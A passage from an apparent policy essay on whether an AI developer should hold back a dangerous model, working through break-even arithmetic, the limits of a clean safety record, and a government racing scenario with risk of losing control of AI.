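Holding back could also raise the yearly risk. If money from departing customers helps a careless rival advance faster, and this adds 1 in 10,000 to the risk with nothing to offset it, *d* is −1 and the break-even share falls to 2.4 percent. If it adds 2 in 10,000, the break-even share falls to zero, and any switching makes matters worse.

The decision can therefore depend on a difference of 1 in 10,000, in either direction, that nobody can measure. A clean record is almost no help, because three years without a catastrophe shows only that the yearly chance is below about 63 percent, by the zero-failure bound used for self-driving cars. Running the same capability tests on a model and its rivals provides better evidence about uplift, but turning uplift into a probability still takes judgment.

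Planning for the worst case doesn't settle the matter either, because both choices could end terribly. The new model could enable an attack if the developer goes ahead, and a reckless rival could win the race if it holds back. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that officials might tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control of AI if the alternative is to fall behind. Suppose a government puts that risk at 10 percent if its own developers finish first and 20 percent if a rival country's do, so racing looks sensible. If the rival reasons the same way, and haste raises the risk to 25 percent whoever wins, both are worse off than if either had let the other finish at a careful pace.

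A developer that uses expected value, as Nichols and Zeckhauser recommended for chemicals, must at least state both chances and defend them. Expected value favors holding back most strongly when a model would be the first to give a dangerous kind of help. That developer also has the least to fear from displacement, because customers cannot yet get the new ability from anyone else.
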